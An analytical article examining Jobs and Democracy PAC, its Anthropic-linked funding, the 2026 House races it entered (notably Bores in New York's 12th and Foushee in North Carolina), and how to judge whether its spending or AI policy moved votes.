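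Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns against corporate influence, objects to industry super PACs built on the Fairshake pattern. It calls them "corporate supremacist" and says companies are using them to choose their own regulators. Its *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counts contributions of $5,000 or more from for-profit corporations, including $189 million from crypto companies. This method misses Anthropic's gifts because they went to a nonprofit. Jobs and Democracy PAC lists no for-profit companies as donors, apart from the advertising firm that issued a refund. Whether the PAC is less subject to corporate influence than Fairshake, or its corporate money is only harder to count, depends on how much weight one gives to Anthropic's restriction.

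Anthropic denied in February that the policies were for its own benefit, saying that "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also said that transparency rules should apply only to the developers of the most powerful models. Most startups would then be exempt, which answers the complaint that large companies want regulation to crush them. The exemption is a weaker reply to White, whose point is about OpenAI, although OpenAI and Anthropic would face the same duties.

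By July the company was also asking for civil penalties, independent evaluation of dangerous models and a way for governments to "slow or block" their release. A power to block the most capable models would fall heavily on Anthropic, which makes some of them. This is the best evidence that the company isn't simply buying favourable rules, although it risks little by asking for a strict law that Congress is unlikely to pass.

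Of the other donors, Woolverton works at Google DeepMind, Markov at Meta and Dillon Bowen, who gave $5,000, at OpenAI. Meta has been funding its own super PACs in Texas and California. The three donors gave $305,000 in total to a cause that, if White is right, helps a competitor of their employers. Their donations are a small part of the money, but a shared belief about AI explains them better than commercial interest does.

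Anthropic employees' beliefs and interests both favour supporting the PAC, and the filings don't show how much each motivated their gifts. Leike was worried about safety before he joined Anthropic. But he and his colleagues can afford gifts of this size because the company has done so well, and many of them presumably own part of it.

The known facts support a narrower charge than critics often make. People at Anthropic paid for a substantial part of the PAC's work, and the company's gifts strengthened the PAC's parent nonprofit. The PAC also helps candidates whose policies Anthropic broadly likes. None of this shows that Anthropic chooses the candidates, which is Carson and Stewart's job. Still, the nonprofit has received two gifts of $20 million from Anthropic and would like a third, so it has an obvious reason to avoid displeasing the company.

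### Carson's policy group and the AI safety movement

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear of AI to capture its regulators. He and others on the right have also linked the company to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time, and whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI risk. On this view, the network is the political arm of an ideological movement, and Anthropic both funds the network and benefits from it. Axios reports that Sacks himself backs Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that planned to score legislators on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose.

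The network has close ties to people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Several of its named donors have worked on AI safety, and Carson's policy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants the government to require tests of advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The group says it opposes preemption "until and unless strong federal guardrails provide adequate safeguards". In February, Anthropic used similar words to describe what Public First Action wanted. Carson helped found both Americans for Responsible Innovation and Public First Action, so their positions are probably similar.

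The PAC and the policy group are legally separate, so a gift to one is not a gift to the other, and the policy group is not among the PAC's listed donors. But the ban on coordination applies to candidates and parties, so it doesn't stop Carson from using what he learns at the policy group about a legislator's views when he decides whom the PAC should support. The policy group doesn't have to name its donors publicly, so outsiders can't tell how much the two groups' donors overlap.

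The PAC's priorities don't seem tailored to Anthropic. It wants to let writers and artists opt out of having their work used to train AI, which would restrict data that every developer depends on. It also wants legal protection for employees who report dangers at AI companies, and clear liability for harm done by AI agents. But it favours easier permits for data centres, which would suit the whole industry and annoy many of the voters who dislike AI.

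## The races it entered and what its money achieved

Jobs and Democracy PAC took sides in six races for the House of Representatives in 2026, and its side won five. It spent 81 per cent of the money on the sixth, the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where its side lost. The amounts below come from Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and cover the period to 1 December 2026.

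| Candidate | District | Position | Spent | Primary | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (D) | New York 12th | For | $15.03 million | Lost to Micah Lasher | |
| Valerie Foushee (D) | North Carolina 4th | For | $1.62 million | Won narrowly | Safe Democratic seat |
| Gabe Evans (R) | Colorado 8th | Against | $599,445 | | Lost to Manny Rutinel |
| Brian Poindexter (D) | Ohio 7th | For | $570,204 | Won | Won |
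| Colin Allred (D) | Texas 33rd | For | $399,676 | Won after a runoff | Safe Democratic seat |
| Bob Brooks (D) | Pennsylvania 7th | For | $263,250 | Won | Won |
| Total | | | $18.49 million | | |

Other counts of the Bores spending are lower. In August, Arizona Capitol Times (2026) put it at $13 million, citing Molly White's tracker. The higher figure fits the PAC's own accounts better, because the PAC had paid out $20.07 million by the end of September and the lower figure would leave more than $3 million of that unaccounted for.

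The PAC spent most of its money on primaries. This included some of the money it spent supporting Poindexter, since it was already advertising for him in April, before Ohio's May primary. By the end of September it had spent nearly everything it had raised, so it could do little in the general election unless its sister organisations sent more.

Gage also credits the Public First network with the win in California's 11th district by Scott Wiener, a state senator who wrote an early bill on frontier AI. Wiener doesn't appear in Jobs and Democracy PAC's filings. Public First PAC has bought no ads, and Defending Our Values supports Republicans, so any help for him probably came from the nonprofit or an ally. One ally on Gage's list is You Can Push Back, a group linked to Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto company Ripple.

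### The primary in New York's 12th district

Jerrold Nadler, first elected to Congress in 1992, did not run again, and eight Democrats competed for his Manhattan seat. Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* lists four leading candidates: state assemblymen Alex Bores and Micah Lasher; George Conway, a lawyer known for attacking Trump; and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. Nadler endorsed Lasher on 9 February 2026.

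Leading the Future had already announced in November 2025 that it would spend millions of dollars to defeat Bores, The Bulwark's *Dems to America* reported. He had sponsored the RAISE Act and few voters knew him, so he must have seemed easy to make an example of.

The attack ads had little to do with AI policy. They criticised Bores from the left for having worked at Palantir, a data company that works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Bores said he had left Palantir because of that work. This was an odd criticism from Leading the Future, whose backers include Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, but it suited Manhattan's Democratic voters. Bores in turn campaigned on the fact that AI investors were trying to stop him.

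Jobs and Democracy PAC joined the race in February 2026, three months after Leading the Future's announcement, and most of its money came later, some of it only eleven days before the vote. Much of the advertising for Bores must have reached voters in the last few weeks, when other candidates and groups were also advertising heavily.

Jobs and Democracy PAC and other groups that favour AI regulation spent $19 million for Bores, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg also put $10 million behind Lasher, Bores's main rival, presumably through an outside group. Counting Bloomberg's money, outside spending was nearly even, at $19 million for Bores and about $18 million against him or for Lasher.

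Lasher won on 23 June with 39 per cent of the vote. Bores came second and Schlossberg a distant third. In his victory speech Lasher told the two AI companies that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

Neither network had much to celebrate. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Leading the Future had spent $8 million to replace one supporter of AI regulation with another, who may be harder on the industry. After the vote, Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have backed Bores, according to an article carried by Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports AI safety laws.

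The Public First network had wanted to claim credit for electing a champion of AI regulation. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a trade group for technology companies, told Rogelberg that it had fallen short.

Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, gave Axios a more flattering account. He said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him to "within a few thousand votes" of a seat. He also thought Leading the Future knew it wasn't responsible for Bores's defeat, because it never celebrated.

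The first half of this is plausible, but if the backlash had most of the effect, Jobs and Democracy PAC's $15 million had less. The two effects are hard to separate because the PAC's ads and the publicity about the attack reached the same voters in the same months. The second half is weaker. When a candidate loses by a few thousand votes, almost anything could have made the difference, including $8 million of attack ads, Bloomberg's $10 million or Nadler's endorsement. Even if its ads worked, Leading the Future had a good reason to keep quiet, because the winner agreed with Bores about AI.

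### Foushee's primary in North Carolina

The PAC's second-largest expense, $1.62 million, supported Valerie Foushee, a sitting member of Congress and one of the Democrats who lead the House commission on AI. Nida Allam, a county commissioner, challenged her from the left. After the vote on 3 March, Foushee led by just over 1,000 votes, and the race was heading for a recount, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). She kept the nomination.

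The PAC's money is more likely to have decided this race than any other. Foushee led Allam by about 1,000 votes, so the lead would have disappeared if about 500 of her voters had switched to Allam. Spending $1.62 million on advertising in one district could plausibly have persuaded that many people. Axios thought the money had probably helped Foushee.

The spending also gave Allam something to attack. She criticised the AI money behind Foushee, even though it came from a network that wants to regulate AI companies and Foushee had no control over it. Many voters won't distinguish between a PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and one whose parent nonprofit took money from Anthropic. Foushee's lead was so small that the criticism could have cancelled much of what the ads gained her.

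### The general election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and Gage puts their gains in the House at more than 40 seats. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, called the election the party's best result since Watergate by some measures. Evans, a Republican, lost his seat in Colorado, and Poindexter and Brooks won seats that Republicans had held. These three results would be impressive in a normal year, but they are less so in 2026, when Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas and South Carolina.

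| Group | Whom it helped | Record in November |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Democrats for AI safeguards | Won Colorado 8th, Ohio 7th and Pennsylvania 7th |
| Defending Our Values | Republicans for AI safeguards | Lost Texas 9th and 35th, Alabama 2nd and Florida 25th; won Nebraska Senate |
| Leading the Future's committees | Allies in both parties | Lost South Carolina Senate, Montana 1st and North Carolina 1st; won Florida 25th and safe seats |
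| Alliance for a Better Future | Republicans friendly to the industry | Lost Senate races in Maine, Michigan and Iowa |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opponents of industry-backed candidates | All five targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Opponents of Republicans who sided with the industry | All six targets lost |

The first two rows come closest to an experiment, because the same nonprofit paid for most of both committees' work, in the same year and in support of similar policies. The Democrats they backed won, and nearly all the Republicans lost. If the money had decided these races, the candidates' party should have mattered less.

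Pete Ricketts, the Republican exception, kept his Senate seat in Nebraska, but even his win is hard to credit to the network. Defending Our Values spent about $250,000 supporting him, while the crypto industry's Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

Leading the Future's defeats have a similar explanation. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The nickname suggests that AI did Graham some harm, but she was also a Republican in a terrible year for Republicans. The two networks opposed each other directly in Florida's 25th district, where Leading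 the Future's candidate, the Democrat, won.

The perfect records of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together should be discounted in the same way. Their eleven targets were ten people, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. All ten lost, and nine were Republicans. The other was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles who lost to a challenger to his left, which a Democratic wave can't explain. His defeat is the best single piece of evidence that attacking a politician over AI money can work, although sitting Democrats have lost to challengers from the left for many other reasons.

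### Counting wins

Super PACs like to report their win rates, which they can inflate by backing likely winners. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. It could still tell a newsletter that its success rate was about 92 per cent. Leading the Future had a similar record in the primaries, where 25 of its 28 candidates had won by July, according to CNBC.

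Jobs and Democracy PAC won five of its six races, a more meaningful record than most PACs' win rates because it relied much less on easy races. Foushee and Allred ran in safe Democratic districts, but both had serious primary opponents, and Allred had to beat a sitting congresswoman, Julie Johnson.

Counting by dollars gives nearly the opposite result. About $3.45 million, or 19 per cent of the PAC's spending, went to the winning side. This measure is harsh, because money has the best chance of mattering in close races, where a candidate is also likely to lose. But it shows how much the PAC staked on one contest, the Bores campaign, where it spent enough to cover its Foushee spending nine times.

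A supporter of the PAC could reasonably propose a third measure, whether the winner favours AI safeguards. By that measure, New York's 12th district counts as a success, though the result did not require the PAC's money.

Bloomberg reported on 7 November 2026 that 10 of the whole network's 17 candidates had won, and that the network said it had spent more than $63 million. Carson had told CNBC in July that the network planned to spend in 50 to 60 races.

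The network's federal filings can account for far less than the $63 million. Even if Defending Our Values spent all the money from its sister organisations on ads, its spending and Jobs and Democracy PAC's would total roughly $27 million. Some of the other $36 million probably went to state races, where groups report to state agencies instead of the FEC. Some will have paid for ads that praise a politician's bill without asking anyone to vote, like the one for Senator Blackburn in Tennessee, and some for staff and polling.

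Some of the $63 million may not have been election spending. Excluding Anthropic's restricted gifts, the network had raised about $60 million by late July, and it may have raised more afterwards.

### Whether the ads moved votes

Research on campaign advertising suggests that the PAC was right to concentrate on primaries. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) studied races from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighbouring counties in different television markets, where similar voters see different numbers of ads. Advertising more than an opponent raised a candidate's share of the vote, and the effect was much larger in races for lower offices than in presidential races. The ads worked mainly by changing voters' minds and had little effect on which party's supporters turned out.

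Kalla and Broockman (2018), however, found in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* that contact from campaigns had an average effect of zero on whom people chose in a general election. Their analysis covered 49 field experiments, and it did find effects in primaries and ballot measures. This is probably because most voters in general elections follow the party label, which can't guide them in a primary where every candidate has the same one.

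Both findings fit the PAC's results. Ads can matter in a narrow primary like Foushee's but usually don't in general elections like the November races. New York was also a primary, but in the first study the effect of ads depends on one side's lead over the other, and Bloomberg's money removed most of the lead Bores would have had.

The polls do not show clearly whether AI itself moved votes. In June, Rogelberg cited a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen faster than that of any other. In a November exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But that question combined AI with data centres, which voters oppose locally over electricity, water and land. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and someone who voted to keep one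 out of town may have no opinion on whether AI developers should publish safety plans.

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that voters also named other issues more often, including corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Hashim, whose publication generally favours regulation, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local contests.

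Many of the ads, including the PAC's ad for Allred, didn't mention AI, which makes it even harder to credit AI policy for the results. Such an ad can help elect someone who favours AI safeguards, but the voters it persuades have not endorsed those safeguards. Allred and Foushee can't claim that the PAC's help gave them a mandate to regulate AI.

### The effect on other politicians

Voters may not have been the main audience for either network's spending, though. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians, a threat from Leading the Future and a promise of help from the Public First network. If so, the $15 million for Bores could have been well spent even though he lost, provided other legislators noticed the help more than the defeat.

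Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs during his state senate campaign and won in the same week that Bores lost. He told Axios that he would keep working on the issue, and Axios concluded that challenging the industry wasn't proving "politically toxic".

Leading the Future also became more cautious. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and did not try to make an example of another candidate on the scale it had with Bores. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that groups wanting faster AI development had spent less than their opponents expected. By Gage's count, groups favouring regulation had spent $44.4 million on federal races as of 6 November, compared with $27.9 million by the industry's groups. Sam Altman, OpenAI's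 chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's PACs less as a result, and the strict bills that appeared within a month of the election are consistent with that. But members had other reasons to be bold. Sledge attributes the industry's retreat mainly to public anger about data centres and jobs, which would have existed without the Public First network's money. The new majority also belongs to the party that was already keener on regulation.

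Fear is also hard to measure. Legislators who decide not to sponsor an AI bill don't usually announce it, so a list of the politicians whom the attack on Bores emboldened would not show how many others it frightened. Jacob Eliosoff, a crypto investor who gave to candidates in both parties, told Curi that the thought of politicians feeling they "can't say anything" moved him to donate. The industry can still make politicians feel that way. Leading the Future finished the midterms with more than $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028.
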